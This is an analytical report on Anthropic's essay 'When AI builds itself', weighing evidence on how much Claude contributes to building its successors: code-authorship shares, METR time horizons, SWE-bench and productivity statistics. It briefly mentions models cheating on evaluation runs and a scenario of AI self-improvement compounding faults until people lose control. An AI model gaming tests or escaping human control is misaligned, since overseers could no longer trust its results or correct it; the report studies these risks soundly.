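# How far AI already contributes to building Anthropic's models: the evidence in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026)

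## What Anthropic published and what it claims

Since the American AI company Anthropic released its first Claude language model in March 2023, its staff have handed Claude more and more of the work of building the next version. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay published on June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark try to measure how far this has gone. The press first picked up the essay's figures on code: Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company accepts into its shared codebase, and the typical engineer gets about eight times as much code accepted as in 2024. The rest of the essay is about whether figures like these show that AI is speeding up the development of AI.

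Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that published the essay. The company announced the Institute on March 11, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The Institute combined three existing teams: one stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, one studies how people use AI, and one tracks the effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic says the Institute has access to information that only the builders of such systems have. On May 7 Anthropic (2026) set out the Institute's research agenda and promised more detail about how the company's own work had sped up. The essay followed four weeks later. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark said the company wanted to give people a sense of what was coming, and that the big story was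 that AI progress would speed up in the coming years.

"When AI builds itself" makes two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that AI already accelerates the development of AI. The second is that this trend may lead to AI that needs no people to develop it. Nearly all of the essay's data bear on the first claim.

### Engineering, research and three levels of task

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a lot of work of different kinds. Anthropic first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then uses feedback and written principles to train it to be useful and behave well. Both stages run on large clusters of specialized chips. Training jobs crash, data turn out to be faulty, and changes that should help sometimes don't.

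Anthropic divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure (the computers, networks and software that training runs on) and overseeing the training itself. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. The two overlap, since testing a research idea usually requires some code.

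Favaro and Clark also grade tasks by how much is left open to the person doing them, basing the grades on how a company assigns work to its employees. A newcomer gets a specified job, such as fixing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people choose the goals, such as what a team should build next quarter.

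The central claim is that Claude does worse the more open-ended the task. Anthropic reports that Claude can carry out specified jobs and, increasingly, can find the method when a person supplies only the goal. Favaro and Clark say that "large performance gaps persist" in choosing goals, in both engineering and research. They treat those gaps as the difference between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

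Favaro and Clark make a stronger claim about engineering than about research, and what they claim about code does not imply that Claude does most of Anthropic's research. In engineering, they write, people no longer need to supply the method. For research, they firmly claim only that Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. Their evidence that Claude can run a whole research project, designing the experiments as it goes, comes from a single demonstration in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

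The missing ability is what researchers call research judgment, or research taste. Anthropic describes it as picking the problems worth working on, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach. Only the choice of problems seems to belong to planning. Ordinary work constantly requires deciding whether to trust a result, so weak judgment could also hurt Claude at the lower levels, on tasks long enough to need such decisions.

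### From laptops to agents that delegate

Anthropic divides the history of its working methods into stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into a text editor. Then came coding agents, AI systems that write, edit and run code by themselves over many steps. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. In the present stage, agents delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, dated "20XX?", agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves later versions of Claude.

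The boundaries between the stages are loose. The timeline lists running code among the things agents can do "now", but the main text describes Claude already running code in 2025. The engineer's job clearly changed. With a chatbot, the engineer had to paste the code in, run it, read the error message and ask again. An agent that runs its own code gets the error message directly, changes a line and tries again, so the engineer may only need to look at the result. Favaro and Clark date the first rise in code output per engineer to this change, and a second, steeper one to 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

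The essay's measurements come from a string of models whose names are easy to mix up. (Opus is the largest of the regular Claude sizes and Sonnet the middle one.) These are the main ones, with their release dates and the part each plays:

- Claude Opus 3, March 4, 2024: the earliest model in the essay's comparison of how long a task Claude can complete
- Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 24, 2025: the next model in that comparison, from the same month as Claude Code
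- Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025: the baseline in a repeated test of making training code run faster
- Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025: the earlier model in the main comparison of research judgment
- Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026: a later model in the comparison of task lengths
- Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026: the model behind most of the newest experimental figures

The date given for Mythos Preview is that of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public but gave it to selected organizations so that they could look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic's own staff had it earlier, and in March 2026 the company was already polling them about how much it helped. This seems to be normal practice. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes in its report on a July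 2025 expert workshop that AI companies often use new models to advance their research before releasing them. Anyone who judges a company's internal speed by its public models may therefore be looking at slightly old tools.

The essay describes Anthropic as it was in the spring of 2026, and the whole list is now out of date. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the launch of Claude Opus 5 to July 24 and Opus 5.5 to September 22, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

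### Recursive self-improvement

The timeline ends with recursive self-improvement, by which Anthropic means an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. "We are not there yet," Favaro and Clark write, "and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." They add that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They give no date, though a month earlier Clark had put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

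Other definitions set a lower bar than this one. Axios, reporting on the essay, described recursive self-improvement as AI systems that "build, test and improve themselves", and someone could argue that this has already begun. CSET uses a separate term, AI R&D automation, for any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. Under that definition, even a snippet copied from a chatbot counts if it saves time. Everything Favaro and Clark measure inside the company is automation in this broad sense, and none of it is recursive self-improvement. The distinction still held in September, when Anthropic released new figures. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development by August, up from none in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from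 a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

Favaro and Clark address a possible obstacle to full automation, which is that the work humans still do may be the work that matters most. In that case, Claude is a capable assistant but could not drive progress alone. They respond that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic holds that Claude now excels at this work. Favaro and Clark therefore argue that even if Claude never acquires good judgment, each person can direct far more work than before and progress still accelerates. They add that judgment might be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

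Favaro and Clark's argument depends heavily on the premise that most progress is incremental. The premise is plausible, but they support it with a couple of examples and no measurement. They also give too little support for the step from there to "compounding acceleration". If each researcher can direct several times as much work, the company speeds up once. For the gains to compound, each better model has to raise the speed again by a worthwhile amount, and shortages of chips or human reviewers could prevent that. The experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. Their views involved different assumptions about how AI research works, and according to the workshop report, new data may not be enough to settle the matter.

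The rest of the essay describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because scaling does not produce judgment or because chips and electricity run short, though today's models still spread through the economy. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely, since none of their curves has flattened yet. In the second, which they think the evidence favors, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and the parts that have not sped up, such as human code review, limit the overall pace. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on computing power. Models might then solve the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions, or the rare faults of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier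 development, provided that several leading labs in several countries stop under the same conditions and can verify that the others have stopped. They argue that a pause by one lab alone would accomplish much less. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, called a slowdown impossible and doubted that Anthropic genuinely wanted one. However, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

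### The kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The benchmarks Favaro and Clark cite measure how long a task models can complete, how well they fix real software bugs and whether they can reproduce published research. These tests measure what a model can do, but as Anthropic points out, they cannot measure how much it speeds up the company that uses it.

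"When AI builds itself" draws on Anthropic's internal material. It reports how much accepted code came from Claude and grades working sessions with Claude Code, counting a session as a success if the agent did the job without needing correction. In a poll, research staff estimated their own gain in output. The essay also covers two experiments, one with a fixed target that the company repeats for each new model and one an open-ended research project. Another test uses real research sessions that went off course to check whether a model would have chosen a better next step than the researcher did. Favaro and Clark also describe individual jobs and quote unnamed employees, some enthusiastic and some a little forlorn.

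Most of the data are the company's own. Anthropic decided what to measure and what to publish, and readers of the essay cannot inspect the underlying code or sessions. A copy of Claude is the judge for both the session grades and the next-step test. The company also had something to gain from attention. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing a week before, after reaching a valuation of $965 billion. That is a reason to read carefully, though it doesn't make any particular figure wrong. In the essay, Favaro and Clark say the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, and they expect that the staff's estimates are somewhat high.

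In comments to Scientific American, Giansiracusa accepted the figures but disputed the conclusions drawn from them, which makes this complaint harder to answer with better data. On this view, more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful but does not amount to "a great leap". To test that, outsiders would need regular measures of research progress as well as code output, but CSET found that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. The essay is itself a voluntary release, though an unusually detailed one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, later made an outside assessment of Anthropic's overall pace.

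## Public benchmarks of what models can do

METR also runs the public benchmark that Anthropic puts first in the essay. It measures a model's ability as a length of time, called a time horizon. If a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person one hour. In two years the horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about four minutes to about 12 hours, which Anthropic takes as evidence that AI progress is accelerating.

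### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average and are asked to finish each task as quickly as possible. It leaves out failed attempts and, when several people finish the same task, combines their times with a geometric mean, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

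Next, the model attempts every task, normally six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people and models generally get the same instructions and tools, and a program can check the result. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated. They then fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.) One way to write the curve is:

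$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when *t* = *h* and 80% when *t* = *h* / 4^(1/*k*), so if *k* were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Anthropic says in a footnote that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability. This adds less support than it might seem to, because the 50% and 80% horizons both come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original time-horizon paper, makes this point in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR. A model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the curve bends to fit the new successes.

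The essay's wording makes this measure easier to misread. Favaro and Clark write that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but a time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model spends on it. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. The essay also speaks of tasks that models can "reliably" complete, but the main measure uses a 50% success rate. That rate is an average over tasks of similar length. For example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gives mixed results on the rest.

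METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. An Anthropic engineer who already knows the codebase might need much less time.

### Doubling every four months or every seven

The seven-month figure comes from METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered models since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the long-run trend with a larger set of tasks and got the same doubling time, 196 days. The four-month figure in the essay describes only the recent, steeper part of the trend.

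A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Doubling every seven months therefore multiplies it by about 3.3 in one year and about 11 in two, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8 in one year and 64 in two.

Anthropic puts the time horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, about an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The horizon grew 180-fold, or about seven and a half doublings, in the 23 months between the releases of Opus 3 and Opus 4.6. It therefore doubled about every three months, faster than the trend the company quotes. Nearly all of the excess comes from the first year, when the horizon rose more than twentyfold. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 it rose eightfold in just under a year, which fits a four-month doubling almost exactly.

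There is a good reason to give that first year less weight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using a more flexible curve to relate how long a task takes people to how difficult it is for AI. The curve is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for a model. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The jump from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 crosses almost the whole flat stretch, and the later jump from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 lies outside it.

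Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models would reach that mark in May 2027 at the four-month rate and in spring 2028 at the seven-month rate. METR's original trend line, which started from a lower point, reached it in 2030. Anthropic's own forecast is more modest. It expects models to do tasks that take a person days in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Even the slower rate would give a horizon of about 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks, by the end of 2027. Anthropic's forecast therefore does not depend on the faster rate, provided that 12 hours is roughly the right starting point.

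METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test contains few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those are guesses. Cotra still considered the result a real surprise. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and the older trend implied somewhat less than 20. One model reached about 12 hours in February.

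Mythos Preview is at the top of METR's scale. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the estimate of "at least 16 hours" gives little indication of how far the model is above Opus 4.6. Analysis choices also affect estimates more near the top of the scale. *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

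METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to assign stronger people to the harder tasks, and outsiders lack the data to test that.

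METR has since extended the test, and the new results appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year. The trend in the essay has therefore continued, at a slightly faster rate if anything.

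The models did worse on the more open-ended tasks in the update. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### SWE-bench and CORE-Bench

SWE-bench tests models on tasks closer to those of an ordinary job. The model gets a bug report and the code of a real open-source project from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a patch. According to Epoch AI, the grader then runs the project's tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. Most developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 such problems from 12 projects, screened by people to remove unfair ones.

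Anthropic reports that models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. A model can saturate the benchmark without scoring 100%, because some of the problems may be unfair. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, so even a perfect programmer might fail some of them. Contamination can instead inflate scores, since the bugs and their fixes are public and a model may have seen the answers in training. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and faulty tests had made the benchmark a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

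CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to rerun everything and confirm that it can obtain the paper's results. In 2024 AI systems managed this about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark. Favaro and Clark call reproducing research "a prerequisite" for doing original research, which seems right. But somebody else has already chosen the question, designed the experiment and written the code. A high score shows that a model can get unfamiliar research software to run and read off the results, which is useful in a lab but far from deciding which experiments to run.

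### From test scores to real work

A program grades SWE-bench patches, but in a real project the maintainers decide which changes to accept. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) compares the program's grades with maintainers' judgments. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025.

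Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR counted 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

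Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. Newer models did better. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 then improved on quality. METR also found signs that maintainers' approval rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is smaller and not statistically significant when only the best model of each period is included.

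The study shows that a test score leaves out the work of reviewing and revising code, which any estimate of how much time AI saves has to include. It does not show that half of Claude's code at Anthropic is useless. Each model in the study had one attempt, whereas an engineer can tell Claude Code what is wrong and ask again. The newest model tested, Sonnet 4.5, is older than every model behind the essay's latest figures. The fixes were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average.

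Kwa's January note takes up the same problem for time horizons. "Doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation," Kwa writes, because a better model may need help less often but fail in more complicated ways. Suppose an engineer has to step in ten times during a job, for six minutes each time. If a new model halves the number of interruptions but each one takes twelve minutes, the engineer still spends an hour on them. Some tasks also need a success rate of 98% or more before it makes sense to hand them over, and a 50% horizon is of little use for judging those. To turn a horizon into a speed-up, METR would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand, a breakdown Favaro and Clark don't give.

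Internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that models can handle much longer tasks in tests than in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that the two companies report for their internal work with METR-style estimates for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, while the internal horizons were roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

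The exact ratios may be unreliable. Naam derived the estimates from Epoch AI's general index of model ability, not from METR's measurements, and real requests may include some that nobody could fulfil. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its ratio could be very different. But the direction agrees with other evidence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

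None of this contradicts the claim that models are improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested that claim on four measures by fitting several kinds of curve to earlier results and checking which best predicted later ones. On three of the measures (Epoch AI's general index, a combined mathematics score and METR's time horizon), an accelerating trend did better than a steady trend since 2023. The finding therefore rests partly on the same data as Anthropic's.

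The best overall fit had separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and older models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, a setup companies have not recently trained for. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which companies can train on intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

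Epoch AI links the acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024, and Claude Code did not appear until February 2025, so coding agents can hardly have started it. They may have helped to sustain it since then, but more computing power and better training methods would also raise benchmark scores. Because these scores don't measure how much AI contributed to building a model, Favaro and Clark use Anthropic's internal records to measure how much AI speeds up the work.

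## Records of how much code Claude writes

Anthropic's records of its own code come closest to showing the change directly. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. It also reports that code merged per engineer per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If an engineer types as much as before and Claude adds four lines for every one of the engineer's, Claude's share is 80% and output is five times what it was. If the engineer instead hands four fifths of the old work to Claude and takes on nothing new, the share is still 80% but output hasn't changed. The eightfold figure therefore matters more for judging whether AI development is speeding up, but it is also much harder to interpret.

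### How Anthropic decides that Claude wrote a line

The 80% is a share of lines merged to production, so it excludes one-off scripts and experiments that never leave a researcher's own files. In a footnote, Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no person typed. People therefore write less than a fifth of the merged lines by hand.

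A rough calculation supports this. If the average engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining fifth is still 1.6 times everything the average engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now spend much of their day directing Claude are unlikely to be typing more code than before, so probably either Claude's share is well above 80% or other programs generate a lot of the rest.

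Favaro and Clark don't describe the attribution system, but Anthropic documents a tool for Claude Code customers that does the same job and may work similarly. When a developer merges a pull request, the tool looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It then compares the added lines with what Claude wrote, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capitalization. If the developer has changed the code by more than 20%, the tool doesn't attribute it to Claude. It also skips blank lines, lone brackets and files that look machine-generated.

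The internal system must differ on that last rule, because auto-generated code is part of its remainder. But the customer tool still shows what this kind of attribution can detect. It credits Claude with a line whether Claude worked out the solution or typed what an engineer had already decided. It also can't match code that someone pasted from a chat window, because no Claude Code session produced it. Anthropic's staff used Claude this way before February 2025. If the internal system has the same gap, "low single digits" is too low a starting point, and the rise to 80% was somewhat less sudden than it looks.

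### The 90% claim

Some coverage led with a higher number, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, though that article also gives the production figure. The 90% is a public estimate by Anthropic's leaders that includes scripts and experimental code. Both numbers can be right, since people probably hand throwaway code to Claude most readily. But such code is hard to count because it never gets merged.

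In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That autumn, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI really wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei answered that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only his first statement.

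In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated that Claude wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts that run once. Redwood had no access to the code and relied on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. Still, a rise from about half in October to more than 80% the following May is plausible.

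Redwood Research guessed that a reasonable version of the prediction would take nine to 15 months to come true, between December 2025 and June 2026. By Anthropic's strict count, it had not clearly come true by May 2026, 14 months after Amodei made it, though it may have, because attribution is incomplete. The prediction did much worse as a forecast about all code everywhere. When The Information asked Claude to grade it in 2025, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had generated only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Those percentages deserve little weight because they come from a chatbot's summary of industry surveys.

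Redwood Research's main request was that Anthropic, if it thinks the number is important, publish it in an official document and specify what it includes. The essay's footnote meets much of this request. It gives the kind of code counted and the direction of the likely errors, but not enough detail for an outsider to repeat the count.

### Newer figures and other companies

Anthropic was vaguer in its next statement, the August 2026 risk report, where it wrote that Claude produces a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the same phrase. This is the same kind of count as the 80% figure, but "large majority" could mean 75% or 95%. Claude was "leading" only 26% of Anthropic's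 model research and development that month, so writing most of the code evidently requires much less than leading most of the work.

Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, which its developers then review. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's models were writing or co-writing about 80% of its code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

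These figures measure slightly different things. "New code" could include code that nobody merges, and "co-authored" could cover a change in which the model wrote a few lines and a person wrote the rest. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* used a looser standard than authorship, reporting that 70% to 90% of code across teams was written "with Claude Code assistance". Because the measures differ, the gap between Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% can't show which company has automated more. The figures do support the conclusion that AI now writes most of the code at all three companies.

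The volume of code is also rising outside AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the platform where most of the world's developers keep their code, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year.

### Eight times as much as when?

The essay gives more than one baseline for the eightfold figure. In the main text, Favaro and Clark compare the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. In the opening summary, they write that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter "as they did from 2021-2025". In a July 2026 note analyzing the figure, Thomas Kwa of METR takes the baseline to be 2021 to 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives the baseline as the first quarter of 2023.

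Most of these differences in the baseline matter little, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024 and any stretch of those years gives about the same multiple. The exception is the summary's version, which includes 2025 if read literally. Output had already begun to climb that year, so including it would raise the baseline and bring the multiple somewhat below eight. The summary is probably loosely worded and refers to the years up to the start of 2025.

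Kwa also gives values for the last three bars of Anthropic's chart. Output per person was about 2.5 times the baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. More than two thirds of the total increase therefore came in the last two quarters.

Favaro and Clark attribute the chart's two bends to Claude being able to run its own code from 2025 and work alone for longer from 2026, and the timing fits. Chatbots were available through 2023 and 2024, but engineers merged no more code per day than before. Kwa links the 2.5 figure to a quarter when Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the 5.8 figure to the arrival of Mythos Preview. But a chart like this can't separate the effect of better models from that of other changes in the same months, such as engineers learning to run several agents at once, or the start of projects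 that needed a lot of new code.

Output growth may also be slowing. Output multiplied by 2.3 between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, but by only 1.4 in the next quarter. The last bar covers only part of its quarter, since the essay came out on June 4, and Kwa's simple exponential fit puts output at more than ten times the baseline by the end of June. Even allowing for the missing weeks, growth was slower than in the quarter before. Three bars are too few to tell whether this is the start of a slowdown or the effect of one unusually large jump when Mythos Preview arrived.

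### Whose output rose eightfold

Favaro and Clark attribute the increase to "the typical engineer", but the figure is an average, calculated by dividing all the code by the number of contributors. Kwa points out that it doesn't measure the median contributor's output. If nine engineers out of ten tripled their output and the tenth produced 53 times as much as before, the average would be eight times the old level, while the typical engineer's output would only have tripled. Anthropic hasn't published how output varies among engineers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the rise is broad or comes mainly from a few people running many agents.

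The average also depends on who counts as an "active contributor", which here means anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months. A salesperson who merged one small fix last summer counts as much as a full-time engineer. Coding agents make it easier for such people to contribute, and each one lowers the average, so the rise among full-time engineers could be more than eightfold. If many occasional contributors had stopped coding, the average would have risen without anyone producing more, but Kwa considers that unlikely. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, was more worried about which population the figure describes.

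### What a line count leaves out

Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. They still take the figure as a sign of acceleration, and add that Anthropic doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, which removes one motive for padding but leaves others. Redwood Research suggested that staff may use Claude as much as possible to learn how to get the most out of it and to test the company's own product, and Kwa mentions that writing code with an agent is often more fun than it used to be.

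Line counts give some indication of how much work someone gets done. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read transcripts of coding sessions and estimated how long the tasks would take. For one METR employee in January, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in those estimates. An imperfect match is expected, because some lines are much harder to write than others, and some code is committed on a later day or never. These data cover only one person in one month, using nearly the same tools throughout. Comparing line counts between 2024 and 2026 is harder, because the way people produce code has changed greatly.

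The same job may now take more lines of code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote longer code on tasks where they could use AI, although the size of the effect was very uncertain. Kwa argues that wordiness can't account for most of the later growth, because it should raise output mainly while AI is taking over the writing. AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and the newest models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them, so most of the rise from 2.5 to eight times must have another cause. Kwa's doubt about this argument is that once people no longer have time to read the code, nothing stops it from getting longer.

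Some of the new code is also code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and completely redoing a project's statistical method for one check. Favaro and Clark describe the same thing at Anthropic more favorably, as exploratory tools and cleanup that staff had long put off. Overdue cleanup can be well worth doing, but people skipped this work when it took more effort, which suggests that they thought most of it less valuable than what they did instead. A line count gives both the same weight.

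The economist Brad DeLong goes further in *Programmer "Productivity"*. He accepts that Anthropic's programmers write a lot more code, but argues that a program that gets longer without doing more is more fragile and has more errors. He recalls a story, probably apocryphal, that IBM measured its contribution to joint projects with Microsoft in lines written, while Microsoft was prouder of the code it had simplified or removed. Favaro and Clark don't explain how they count deleted lines. If they count only additions, an engineer who replaces 1,000 lines with 100 better ones gets credit for just the 100.

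*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best outside evidence on how far writing more code leads to more finished software. It combines the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with data on which AI tools each one used, and compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. After developers adopted coding agents that work alongside them, such as Claude Code, they wrote more than eight times as many lines of code (a 741% increase), which is close to Anthropic's figure. Their pull requests rose by only 65%, and their releases, the finished versions that users can install, by 20%.

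Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. The effects also grew around the launches of major models, which supports Favaro and Clark's explanation of the bends in their chart. But the study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, which presumably includes much of Anthropic's code. A tool that makes training runs easier to monitor can speed up research without being released. The 20% is therefore a poor estimate of what Anthropic gained, but the study shows that an eightfold rise in lines is compatible with a small rise in finished work.

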